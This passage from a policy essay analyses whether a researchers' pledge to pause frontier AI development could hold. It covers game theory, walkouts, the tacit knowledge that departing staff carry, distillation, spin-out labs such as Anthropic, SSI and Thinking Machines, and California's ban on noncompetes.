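Confidence that others will stop is enough only for people who would then prefer to stop too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so a promise to stop needs enforcement. Carlsmith argues that an AI race can instead resemble a stag hunt, where each side prefers to stop if the other stops. In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Rushing while the other side holds back would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, and winning may not be worth that. His example concerns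 countries, but researchers who believe in the danger could reason the same way, while those who don't would have no reason to sign an agreement to stop.

The pledge takes effect only if all seven labs reach N signatures, so a shortfall at any one of them would block it. If each lab had an 80% chance of reaching N, independently of the others, the pledge would have about a 21% chance of taking effect. News of signatures at one lab might encourage people at the next, which would improve the odds. Lowering N would also improve them, but then fewer people would stop work.

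Leaving out the labs that are hardest to persuade would bring back the original problem, because those labs could overtake the ones that paused. One commenter compared capability scores in May 2026 and put the labs they trusted least, including Meta and xAI, two to five months behind the leader. Those labs could close that gap during a year-long pause.

A walkout also faces practical barriers. The author knows of no way to verify a work email address without risking that the employer finds out. The survey planned as the first step would probably need an ethics board's approval, and therefore a university or similar partner. People who walk out could lose their jobs and, in some cases, their visas. Chinese researchers might face government scrutiny and consequences beyond dismissal.

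A walkout also slows a lab only if its computers can't do the research without the people. The compute argument depends on the reverse, that people can't do the research without the computers. Both conditions hold if research requires people and computers in fairly fixed proportions, as in Whitfill and Wu's second model. If each can easily replace the other, both arguments weaken, because people who leave can manage with few chips and a company can use AI agents to keep working through a strike. The pledge's author thinks labs still need their researchers, but agreed with a commenter that the time in which a walkout could have a major effect may be running out.

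### If only the cautious leave

Hirschman also saw that exit can destroy voice, because the people who care most about quality, and would have complained the loudest, are often the first to leave. He thought Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from trucks partly because the customers most likely to complain had already switched.

The same thing could happen at an AI company. Suppose 40 of a lab's 100 researchers favour a slowdown, and the pledge needs 30 signatures from each lab. If 20 of the 40 resign in protest, supporters fall from 40% of the staff to 25%, and the lab can no longer supply enough signatures. Managers will also meet less resistance to the next risky decision.

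Resigning can still do some good, because people who leave can speak more freely and may build a more careful company. Axios traces Anthropic's founding to disagreements about safety, but Anthropic also became another lab at the frontier. Staying is probably better for employees whose colleagues are close to acting together, though those whose warnings have no effect have less to lose by leaving.

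The pledge is meant to avoid this loss of cautious staff by asking people to stop work without resigning, but employers may not allow that. A company that dismissed everyone who walked out would lose many of its most cautious researchers in one day, and the people who had kept working would then run the lab.

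## What a departing researcher takes along

A researcher who leaves a paused company may take documents and code, memories of which experiments worked, practical skill in training large models, and friends who follow later. How much an outside lab gains depends on how quickly each of these loses value and on whether one person can pass it on.

### What leavers know

A departing researcher can use copied files immediately, but the former employer may be able to trace them and sue under trade-secret law. Engineers write a lab's training code for its own chips, data and software, so a smaller lab would probably need a team to rework it. The code also goes out of date as the company improves its methods. Losing a finished model's weights, the numbers that training produces, is far more dangerous. One person might be able to steal them, and anyone with enough chips could then run the model without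 knowing how the company made it. The stolen model stays valuable until other labs have something as good.

A company cannot stop departing researchers from remembering its results, and that knowledge could spare a new lab many expensive experiments. Knowing which experiments failed is also useful, and labs have little reason to publish their failures.

Suppose an outside lab has ten ideas for improving its training, only one of them works, and each takes a month to test. Trying them in random order, the lab will take five and a half months on average to find the one that works. A new hire who already knows which one it is cuts that to a month. A new hire who knows only which six ideas failed still saves the lab three months on average, because finding the right one among the remaining four takes an average of two and a half months.

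The real saving is probably smaller, because a method that failed in one lab's models may work in another's, and a researcher at a large company sees only some of its experiments. One person can pass on an important result, but reconstructing everything that went into a frontier model would probably take several people from different teams.

The results a departing researcher remembers lose much of their value once a company releases a product that shows what is possible. Epoch AI reports that after OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model (one that works through a problem step by step before answering), several labs produced their own within months, some with several times less compute. Epoch's essay also mentions a rumour that Anthropic needed only about two weeks. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months, before DeepMind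 published the details. The team's system scored 80.3% on a measure of protein structure prediction, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. The missing details might explain the difference, but the team may also have used about half as much compute.

These cases suggest that a secret method is most valuable before anyone outside the company knows it works. After that, a departing researcher who can explain it might save a competent rival a few months.

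Practical skill stays useful for longer because it also applies to the next model. Someone who has worked on large training runs has learned to notice when one is going wrong and to judge whether to stop it. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and can't fully write down. Team members also hold different parts of it, since the person who recognises a bad run may not know how to repair the cluster or prepare the data.

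A departing researcher can also bring colleagues, as Jeff Dean did when he left Google with three others. This could matter more than anything one person remembers, because a group has skills that no member has alone. Friendships don't go out of date as training methods do, but a departing researcher's contacts gradually move to other jobs. Friendships also don't guarantee a stable team, as the departures from Thinking Machines Lab showed.

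### What nuclear weapons show about know-how

MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) used historical records and designers' recollections to study how much bomb-making depends on know-how. It distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which people can't effectively pass on by "entirely impersonal means" (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if weapons design stopped and no new designers learned the craft, the bomb would be uninvented in an important but qualified sense. A country that wanted it back would have to do something closer to reinventing it than copying it.

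The people who built the first atomic bomb underestimated how much practical skill they would need. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering work that the physicists hadn't expected.

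Later nuclear programmes had better information and still struggled. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), describes how the Soviet Union obtained plans from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for it at Los Alamos, but still took four years to build a bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had. Britain had Fuchs and other Los Alamos veterans, and also had trouble copying the American design. In 1982 China reportedly gave Pakistan blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs, but this seems to have done little to speed up Pakistan's programme.

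These delays are weaker evidence for tacit knowledge than they look, because each country also had to build factories and find materials. The Soviet Union had to create an entire nuclear industry. A better comparison is the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which the United States set up in 1952. Its designers worked in the same country as Los Alamos and had access to all of its written knowledge, yet their first two tests failed, and one didn't knock down the tower that held the device. But Livermore used new designs and materials, so its staff might have failed less often if they had copied proven ones.

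Hiring one experienced person can sometimes give a laboratory a skill it lacks. When the physicist Merle Tuve wanted to build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, in the 1930s, he hired a graduate of the Berkeley laboratory that had invented it. The Berkeley group had published many papers, but according to Dennis, only people who had already built a cyclotron could build one elsewhere. Tuve was an outstanding experimenter with his own laboratory, so he lacked only that experience. A rich AI company with plenty of chips and a competent staff is in a similar position.

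Dennis accepts that tacit knowledge matters, but less than the word "uninvention" suggests. He concludes that a programme without it will fail more often early on, cost more and take longer, but probably won't stop. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of know-how as one part of dismantling a weapons programme, along with the loss of its materials and institutions. On both accounts, a country that kept its factories and its determination could eventually relearn the know-how it had lost.

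Know-how gets easier to acquire as a field matures. PCR, a method for copying DNA, once worked only in laboratories that had an exceptionally skilled technician, but now laboratories buy a machine for it. Something similar is probably happening in AI as labs build their skills into software and coding agents. AI researchers can also repeat a small failed experiment within days, while a weapons designer had to wait for another nuclear test. US weapons laboratories needed about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good designer, and had only about 50 people at that level even at the height of the Cold War. An outside AI lab could surely train its staff faster than that, so a lack of experienced people would probably delay it less than the nuclear cases suggest.

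### What outside labs learn without hiring anyone

A departing researcher matters less if the new employer could have learned the same things anyway. Economists have estimated how much companies gain from each other's research. In one study that Epoch AI cites, a company's market value rose by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology raised their research spending by 10%. That includes gains from hiring, copying and reading published work, so we can't tell from it how much knowledge moved with staff. Market value is also a poor measure of technical progress.

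AI companies can also learn from a rival's product through distillation. The word now means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that Anthropic found five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

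In December 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk published an analysis of what would happen to Chinese AI if the United States slowed down. It compares Chinese labs to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. Besides distilling American models, the labs can wait for training data to get cheaper, read about promising techniques, steal secrets, or pick up ideas that spread by word of mouth.

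The analysis relies on an estimate by the think tank IFP. The leading US labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, that should put the US labs about 13 months ahead. IFP then estimates, partly from experiments with DeepSeek's R1 model, that distillation shortens this lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months is close to the average gap of seven months that Epoch AI has observed since 2023.

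A 16-fold gap in compute is four doublings. If every doubling matters equally, each is worth about three and a quarter months, and distillation is worth two doublings. This matches 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, which compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

The calculation assumes that the past relationship between compute and capability still holds and that experiments with R1 are a fair guide to today's models. The second assumption is shaky, because when DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's outputs, the compute saved ranged from several-fold on a set of science questions to a hundredfold or more on a set of maths problems. IFP had to turn results like these into a single number of months.

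The observed gap is uncertain too. Epoch's average of seven months covers a range from four to 14, and it measures how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese ones are now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this lag from the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier, which is harder to estimate and matters more in a pause.

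Epoch also measures the lag from public release. ChinaTalk's author adds about two months because US labs often keep their best models in-house first, and suspects that following US labs saves Chinese labs more than 6.5 months. Together, these adjustments imply that Chinese labs would be more than 15 months behind without US labs to follow, which is hard to reconcile with a compute gap worth 13 months. Either compute matters more than IFP thinks or at least one of the adjustments is too large.

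Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, which is close to IFP's figure. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) thinks people exaggerate the overall effect of distillation and that Chinese progress wouldn't slow much without it, though he accepts that outputs from frontier models help a lab start training its own model to reason.

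Recent events have not settled this dispute. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap could grow from 3–6 months to about 9. But the US government had also made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad, and Zhipu AI reportedly delayed its releases because it had too few chips. If the gap does grow, it will be hard to tell which restriction was responsible.

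None of these estimates separates out the effect of staff movement. If former employees of US labs helped Chinese companies, the seven-month gap already reflects their contribution. It may be small, since most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in tighter controls on its competitors, says that Chinese labs have world-class talent and that a shortage of compute holds them back. If so, more chips would help them more than a few additional experienced researchers would.

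The Chinese figures are a poor guide to how far an outside lab in California would trail the frontier, because it can hire from OpenAI or Anthropic without asking anyone to emigrate. They do show that a lab can stay within about seven months of the frontier even when relatively few researchers move to it. An American lab that used the same methods and also hired departing researchers might get closer.

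Hiring also complements distillation. A model's outputs show what it can do but not how the company trained it or what the company tried first. Epoch notes that distillation is unlikely to be enough for strong reasoning across many kinds of task. A lab still has to build environments where its model learns by trial and error, and hiring someone who has done that before could save it time.

### What changes when the leaders stop

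Leaks by distillation depend on the leaders continuing to produce better models. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese press account in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he said that copying Claude would at best let ByteDance keep closing the gap, and that overtaking that way would be hard. Another report attributed the ban to fear of the White House.

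IFP's figures give a rough estimate of how distillation would affect a pause. Suppose every leading lab stops improving its models but keeps selling the existing ones. An outside lab that is 13 months behind without distillation, but 6.5 months behind with it, could match the paused models after about six and a half months. It would then have nothing better to copy. If it relied on its own compute and research after that, it would surpass them only about 13 months into the pause. It might do so sooner by using trial-and-error training to improve a distilled model.

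If the outside lab hires people whose knowledge is worth two months of work, it matches the paused models after four and a half months and can move past them after 11 months. Hiring more people from the same teams would add less, since they would mostly know the same things. In this simple model, a group of departing researchers brings both dates forward once but doesn't make the lab permanently faster. The two-month figure is invented, and nobody has measured the real one.

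The model leaves out the work that departing researchers do at their new lab. Their knowledge of old results gives the lab a one-time benefit, but they can keep having ideas, running experiments and training new colleagues. A lab that was short of such people would benefit for as long as they stayed.

A pause also keeps a departing researcher's knowledge current. Normally, a researcher who spends six months between jobs falls behind the frontier. If the frontier has stopped moving, they still know the best methods available, and no new release has revealed those methods to everyone else. Making researchers wait before joining a competitor therefore protects less of a company's knowledge during a pause than during a race.

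The amount of new knowledge a paused company produces depends on what it has stopped. If it halts large training runs but allows small experiments, its staff will keep finding methods they could take elsewhere. If it only reduces its compute, its models will keep improving, but more slowly. At IFP's rate, halving its compute would shorten its lead by about three months, so ChinaTalk expects such limits to use up some of the US lead but probably not all.

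ChinaTalk expects delayed releases to preserve or even widen the true gap with Chinese labs, because those labs would have fewer new models to distill. But the company's staff would still work with the unreleased models and know how the company built them. A single departing researcher could tell a rival things that millions of queries to the public models would not reveal. Fewer researchers would have a reason to leave, though, because their work would continue much as before.

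## What spin-out labs have achieved, from Anthropic to the labs of 2026

Earlier spin-out labs are the best guide to what departing staff could do during a pause. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and had the top-ranked language model about three years later. Several newer labs started with more money than Anthropic did, but none founded since 2024 has publicly shown a frontier model.

### Anthropic

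Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020, and a group of colleagues went with him or soon followed. Anthropic had seven founders, according to Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in new AI labs. They included Amodei's sister Daniela, who had run safety and policy at OpenAI. Tom Brown had led the engineering of GPT-3, the language model that ChatGPT grew out of. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had helped work out the scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more compute and data. Together, the founders knew how to build the best language model of the day and had good reason to expect a bigger one to be better.

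In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied that Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI over its deal with Microsoft or because they disliked selling products. He described a disagreement about how to develop powerful AI carefully, and said that starting a company was more productive than continuing to argue with someone else's vision. This is one side's account, given after the two companies had become rivals.

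Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Anthropic raised another $580 million in April 2022, most of it from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its executives. It had therefore raised about $700 million before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. ChatGPT came out that November. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Supporters see this as a company giving up a lead out of caution. But outsiders can't check how good the 2022 model was, and a small company with no product might have waited anyway. The restraint was also mild, because Anthropic delayed only the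 release and continued its research.

In March 2024, a little over three years after Anthropic's founding, its Claude 3 Opus overtook OpenAI's GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. By then Amazon and Google had committed several billion dollars to Anthropic. OpenAI regained first place within weeks, but Anthropic has stayed among the leaders.

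People who worry about AI disagree about whether Anthropic's founding helped. One argument that it did is that a lab at the frontier can set an example for the others. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied more dangerous models to stricter safety measures. OpenAI published something similar that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The timing is consistent with Anthropic's having influenced them, but its example can't be the full explanation, because the British government had also asked leading AI companies for such policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023.

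The case against Anthropic is that it gave OpenAI a serious competitor. Radical Ventures notes that the company increasingly concentrated on coding, the most commercially important use of AI. People who left OpenAI wanting more caution now run one of the companies that the others feel they must keep up with. Anthropic may have improved how labs test their models and also shortened the time they had to do it.

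Nobody knows what would have happened if the founders had stayed at OpenAI. The company might have moved faster with some of its best researchers still there, or slower because it would also have kept some of its most cautious ones.

Anthropic is better evidence of how fast departing staff can work than of what they would do during a pause. Its founders left a company that was racing to develop AI because they wanted more caution, whereas a pause would mostly drive out the people who worry least about AI's risks. A lab founded by those people might be just as capable as Anthropic and much harder to bring into an agreement.

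### Why disagreements lead to new companies

In 1957 eight scientists and engineers left Shockley Semiconductor Laboratory in California. They had clashed with its founder, the Nobel Prize winner William Shockley, over his management and his decision to focus on the four-layer diode, a device he had invented, rather than silicon transistors. Sherman Fairchild's camera company backed them with about $1.4 million. Within about a year their new company, Fairchild Semiconductor, was selling silicon transistors to IBM. Shockley's laboratory never became a commercial success. Fairchild later lost staff in the same way, including Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore, who left in 1968 to start Intel.

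This is close to what a pause could provoke. A manager took resources away from a line of work, and the people who believed in it left and finished it elsewhere. The big difference is cost. Fairchild's $1.4 million is about $16 million in today's money, which would rent roughly 1,000 H100s for a year, far too few to train a frontier model.

Klepper and Thompson (2010) model such departures in *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs*. In their model, colleagues with incomplete information reach different conclusions about the same idea. Someone who thinks the company is making the wrong choice leaves once the disagreement is large enough that the expected gain from a new firm exceeds the cost of starting one. Klepper also found that the leading early American carmakers produced more and better spin-outs than weaker firms did. If AI is similar, frontier labs should produce strong competitors.

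A pause would create a large disagreement between managers and researchers in a single day. On Klepper and Thompson's account, a company could reduce the number of spin-outs by showing its researchers the evidence that persuaded the managers to stop, because people who have seen the same evidence are less likely to disagree. Bonuses make leaving more expensive but don't reduce the disagreement.

Researchers don't always leave because of disagreement, though. Jeff Dean's group seems to have left Google on good terms, according to *Four top Google AI researchers form new startup* (Kumar, 2026).

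### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left in May 2024. A month later he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. The founders called a safe version of it "our mission, our name, and our entire product road map" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). The company plans to build nothing else, so it has no customers to please in the meantime.

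Investors have put a great deal of money into this plan. SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a $5 billion valuation. Within months its valuation had risen more than sixfold, although The Decoder pointed out that SSI still had no product or stated business model. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to invest another $5 billion, a source told Reuters (Seetharaman, 2026, *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says*). That brought SSI's total funding to about $8 billion, more than eleven times what Anthropic had raised before ChatGPT's release.

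SSI has published nothing that would let outsiders judge its research. The closest thing to a review came from Nvidia, which said it decided to partner with SSI after unusual access to its "closely guarded" work, according to Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever’s AI venture*. Sutskever said the research was "worthy of scaling up". Nvidia's engineers are well qualified to judge that, but Nvidia also makes its money from companies that scale up. The two companies say Nvidia's chips will give SSI about ten times as much compute as before.

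The company has also lost a founder, its chief executive Gross, who left for Meta in 2025. CNBC reported that Meta had first tried to buy SSI and that Sutskever had refused. SSI now has only about 50 staff, according to FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, a set of forecasts about six new labs. FutureSearch found only two people there who had publicly held senior jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

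SSI may be silent because it has little to show, or because it has something and sees no reason to tell anyone. According to Kahn and Goldman (2026), *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, Sutskever had said that SSI might release nothing until it found a fundamentally better way to make powerful models safe. This silence is a problem for a pause, because companies that watched only public rankings wouldn't notice if SSI overtook them. Its data centres would be easier to see than its models. FutureSearch's central forecast is that they will draw 0.29 gigawatts at the end of 2028, about 15% of what OpenAI's drew at the end of 2025, although newer chips will do more computation per watt.

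### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, announced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with one of the strongest founding teams of any spin-out. The lab had already recruited about 30 researchers from top labs, 20 of them from OpenAI, according to Contrary Research. Its co-founders included John Schulman, who had also co-founded OpenAI, and two former OpenAI vice-presidents, Barret Zoph and Lilian Weng. By July 2025 it had raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation.

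The established companies soon began hiring those people away. In August 2025 Meta approached more than a dozen of the lab's researchers and reportedly offered one co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, $1.5 billion over several years. He left for Meta that autumn. In one week in January 2026 the lab lost five more people, including Zoph and another co-founder, Luke Metz, and four of the five joined OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*. After Weng left in July, only two of the six co-founders remained. By November about a third of the team had left, according to Стаценко (2026), in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*.

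Kahn and Goldman give several likely reasons. New labs can't pay as much cash to as many people, and their stock is riskier and harder to sell. They may also struggle to get enough chips. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with the lab's staff said the departures were about money more than anything else, though unclear product plans had also frustrated some people. The researcher suspected that OpenAI made its offers partly to hurt the lab's fundraising, since investors dislike seeing founders leave.

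If that was the aim, it didn't work for long. In November 2026 the lab was close to raising $5 billion at a $40 billion valuation, according to *Инвесторы удвоили ставку на Thinking Machines Lab* (2026). That valuation was below the $50 billion it had discussed a year earlier, but more than three times its 2025 valuation. In September Nvidia was expected to supply about half of the money, according to *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026).

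Thinking Machines released its first full language model, Inkling, in July 2026, 17 months after Murati announced the company. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026) gave it 41 points on an index that combines several tests. That was the best score for any American model that people can download and run themselves, but only thirteenth among the roughly 100 models on the index, according to FutureSearch. The team had many OpenAI veterans but still used competitors' models to help train Inkling. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the lab trained Inkling from scratch, but that the last phase of training used data from other companies' open models, including one from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI.

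The return of researchers from Thinking Machines to OpenAI shows that big companies can win back people who leave, but it is weaker evidence that a paused company could. OpenAI could offer them valuable stock, far more compute and a place at the frontier. A paused company would have less frontier work to offer, and perhaps less valuable stock. Its own staff might then start to see a lab like Murati's as the better place to work.

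### The neolabs

Journalists use the term "neolabs" for SSI, Thinking Machines and similar research-led AI companies founded since about 2024, many by veterans of the frontier labs. The Economist counted 29 neolabs founded over two years, which had raised $23 billion in total (cited in Singh, 2026, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*). Fewer than 35% had a commercial product, and only slightly more than half had published any code.

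Radical Ventures gives a higher count, more than 40 labs and $40 billion in funding, over a longer period. It invests in several of them, so it has a reason to make the field look exciting. But it also reports that the frontier labs have raised nearly $400 billion, about ten times as much as all the neolabs together. It counts more than 40 neolab founders from Google DeepMind, more than from the other three frontier labs combined.

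The table compares some of the best-known labs. The last column uses FutureSearch's central forecasts. In these, a model counts as frontier if it ranks in the top five on a recognised index, or if it is unreleased and independent experts judge it to be that good.

| Lab and founding date | Where the founders came from | Money raised | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2021 | OpenAI | About $700 million by April 2022 | Reached in about 3 years |
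| Reflection AI, March 2024 | Google DeepMind | About $4.6 billion | None yet; forecast for October 2031 |
| Safe Superintelligence, June 2024 | OpenAI; a former Apple AI executive | About $8 billion | None known; forecast for April 2031 |
| Thinking Machines Lab, February 2025 | Mostly OpenAI | $2 billion, with $5 billion more under negotiation | None yet; forecast for January 2032 |
| Ineffable Intelligence, November 2025 | Google DeepMind | $1.1 billion | None yet; forecast for October 2036 |
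| Mirendil, about the start of 2026 | Anthropic | $200 million | None yet; no forecast |
| Discovery Loop, August 2026 | Google | $1.2 billion | None yet; forecast for January 2038 |

Some neolabs want to automate research, which makes them especially relevant to a pause on automated AI research. Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta left Anthropic in December 2025 and founded Mirendil, which wants to use AI to speed up work in fields such as biology and materials science, according to The Decoder's *Ex-Anthropic researchers launch AI startup Mirendil to tackle scientific research*. Core Automation, which the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek started in 2026, works on models that keep learning after their initial training, known as continual learning.

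Discovery Loop is the most prominent of these labs. Its four founders want AI to propose a hypothesis, run the experiment, evaluate the result and learn from it. They are starting with machine-learning research, and the company will be its own first customer, according to Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026). If Google stopped automated research, Discovery Loop could continue it.

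*Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) reports that in December, four months after its launch, Discovery Loop had 43 staff and had run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops. A loop could be anything from a real advance to a slightly faster piece of code. Dean also wrote that each person was at least ten times as productive as people he had seen elsewhere, but he didn't say how he had measured this. The hiring figures are easier to believe and perhaps more worrying for a pause. The company received thousands of applications in its first 24 hours and held more than 400 interviews before it had an office.

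A new lab can also be well under way before its founder resigns. David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), officially left in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* that a friend of Silver's had registered the company the previous November. A partner at the investment firm Flying Fish had approached Silver in early 2024, hoping to invest if he ever started a company. By April 2026 Ineffable had $1.1 billion, and by September it had hired four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues. If investors already keep in touch with researchers like this, a pause could produce funded competitors within months.

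Some spin-outs would not weaken a pause. Miles Wang left OpenAI to start a drug-discovery company, and investors discussed putting in $200 million before it had a name (Dina, 2026, *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup*). Someone who moves from training frontier models to designing medicines is no longer doing the work that a pause forbids. The same may be true of AMI Labs, the company of Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist. It hopes to build systems that understand the physical world and doesn't expect language models to reach human-level AI.

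The forecasts in the table suggest that most neolabs are many years from the frontier, but FutureSearch's ranges are very wide. Its range for SSI runs from November 2027 to July 2039. The forecasts also assume a race in which the leading labs keep improving.

Thinking Machines' second-generation model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 31 in November 2026, according to ANI's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*. The first Inkling scores about 25 on the same revised scale, so the lab gained about six points in less than four months. In the autumn, a model needed 54 for fifth place. If the leaders stopped and the lab kept gaining points at the same rate, it would reach fifth place after about 14 months, in early 2028, about four years earlier than the forecast. This estimate is rough because it relies on only two scores, and the last points may be much harder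 to gain than the first.

Most of these labs also depend on someone else's chips. Reflection AI pays SpaceX $150 million a month for computing capacity under a lease that either side can end with 90 days' notice, according to FutureSearch. If SpaceX joined a pause, it could cut Reflection off within three months. Ámbito's *Neolabs* reports that another neolab, Flapping Airplanes, has raised $1 billion to find ways to train models with less data and compute. If it succeeded, control over chips would be less useful for enforcing a pause.

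### How large companies take founders back

In a hiring-and-licensing deal, a large company hires a start-up's founders and best staff and pays the start-up for a licence to use its technology. The start-up can pass most of that money on to its investors, and it continues with its remaining staff. The large company gets the people faster than it would through a takeover and may avoid a merger review.

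In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff, including Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded both Inflection and DeepMind. It reportedly paid about $650 million in the deal. Amazon hired the founders of Adept, another AI start-up, three months later. Britain's competition regulator decided that Microsoft's deal counted as a merger, but let it go ahead.

Google's experience with Character.AI is the most relevant to a pause. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas built a chatbot at Google, but the company wouldn't release it, reportedly because of concerns about safety and fairness. They left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which released its own chatbot. To get both men back, Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion for a licence in August 2024, but Shazeer left again for OpenAI less than two years later. Google's restraint thus led two important researchers to leave and release the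 kind of product it had held back.

If a few people left a pausing company to found a lab, the company could use such a deal to hire them back and assign them to permitted work. But it would have to do so again for the next group, and each payout would encourage more people to leave, because founding a lab is much less risky if failure is likely to lead to a well-paid job at a large company. Radical Ventures treats this kind of exit as its middle scenario for a neolab, between reaching the frontier and running out of money. It also warns that natural buyers are becoming scarcer and that regulators are looking more closely at these deals.

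The result also depends on who hires the staff. The same kind of deal would weaken a pause if the buyer were a rich company that had not joined the pause.

### Judging from the survivors

Anthropic gets so much attention because it succeeded. According to Radical Ventures, investors cite OpenAI and Anthropic as "existence proofs" when they back new labs. Those two examples show that a new lab can succeed, but not how often new labs do.

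Between 2019 and 2022, people from Google, DeepMind and OpenAI founded Anthropic, Cohere, Character.AI, Adept and Inflection. Cohere chose to sell AI to businesses instead of competing for the best general model, and the last three lost their founders through the deals of 2024. Anthropic is the one success among the five, and the true success rate is probably lower because these are the companies people still remember. Elon Musk's xAI, which he started in 2023 with researchers from several leading labs, is a second success. Its Grok 3 model topped Chatbot Arena in February 2025, less than two years later. But Musk could raise billions and build an enormous data centre, which few departing researchers could do.

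It is also too early to call the neolabs failures. Anthropic had no public product two years after its founding, and most of the neolabs are younger than that. Some will probably need only more time and chips to succeed, while others will run out of money or see their staff return to their old employers.

Even if most new labs fail, one successful competitor could be enough to end a pause. Investors can likewise profit from backing ten labs if only one succeeds. If each of The Economist's 29 neolabs had an independent 3% chance of catching up with the paused companies before the pause ended, the probability that at least one would succeed would be about 59%. Their chances aren't independent, since many of these labs need Nvidia's chips and a shortage would hold them back together. This correlation makes it more likely that none succeeds, but also that several do if chips are plentiful.

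## California's ban on noncompetes and the legal limits that remain

A noncompete is a contract term that bars an employee from working for or founding a competitor for a time after leaving. Most American states enforce reasonable ones, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), but California does not. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. A California company that paused could sue people who took its secrets and pay others to stay, but it couldn't enforce a promise not to join a rival.

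### What section 16600 forbids

In 1872, California's legislature voided almost all agreements that limit a person's right to work in their profession, according to Burnham Brown's *Analysis of Edwards v. Arthur Andersen, LLP* (2008). The ban is now section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which voids "every contract by which anyone is restrained from engaging in a lawful profession", with a few exceptions, as Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024) records.

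Federal courts in California used to accept noncompetes that barred someone from only a small part of their trade. The state's Supreme Court rejected that approach in Edwards v. Arthur Andersen (2008). Raymond Edwards was an accountant whose contract barred him from serving clients he had worked for during the previous 18 months, and any client of his Los Angeles office for 12 months, according to Quimbee's *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen LLP*. When his employer collapsed, the bank HSBC offered him a job on condition that he sign a release. He refused and lost the offer, his old job and his severance pay, according to Proskauer's *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen LLP, 44 Cal. 4th 937 (2008)* (2008). The court held that his noncompete was void even though it left him free to work for everyone else.

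That decision rules out even a narrow noncompete at a pausing lab. A clause that barred researchers only from frontier training runs for six months would still restrain them from practising their profession.

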